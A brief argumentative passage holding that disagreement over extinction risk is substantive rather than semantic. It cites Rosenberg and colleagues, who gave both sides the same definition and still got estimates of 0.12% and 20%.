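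Someone who calls a dispute verbal should be able to state both meanings and show that the parties agree about everything else at issue. People who dismiss the argument about extinction as semantics can't do this, because Rosenberg and colleagues gave both sides the same definition and they still gave answers of 0.12% and 20%.
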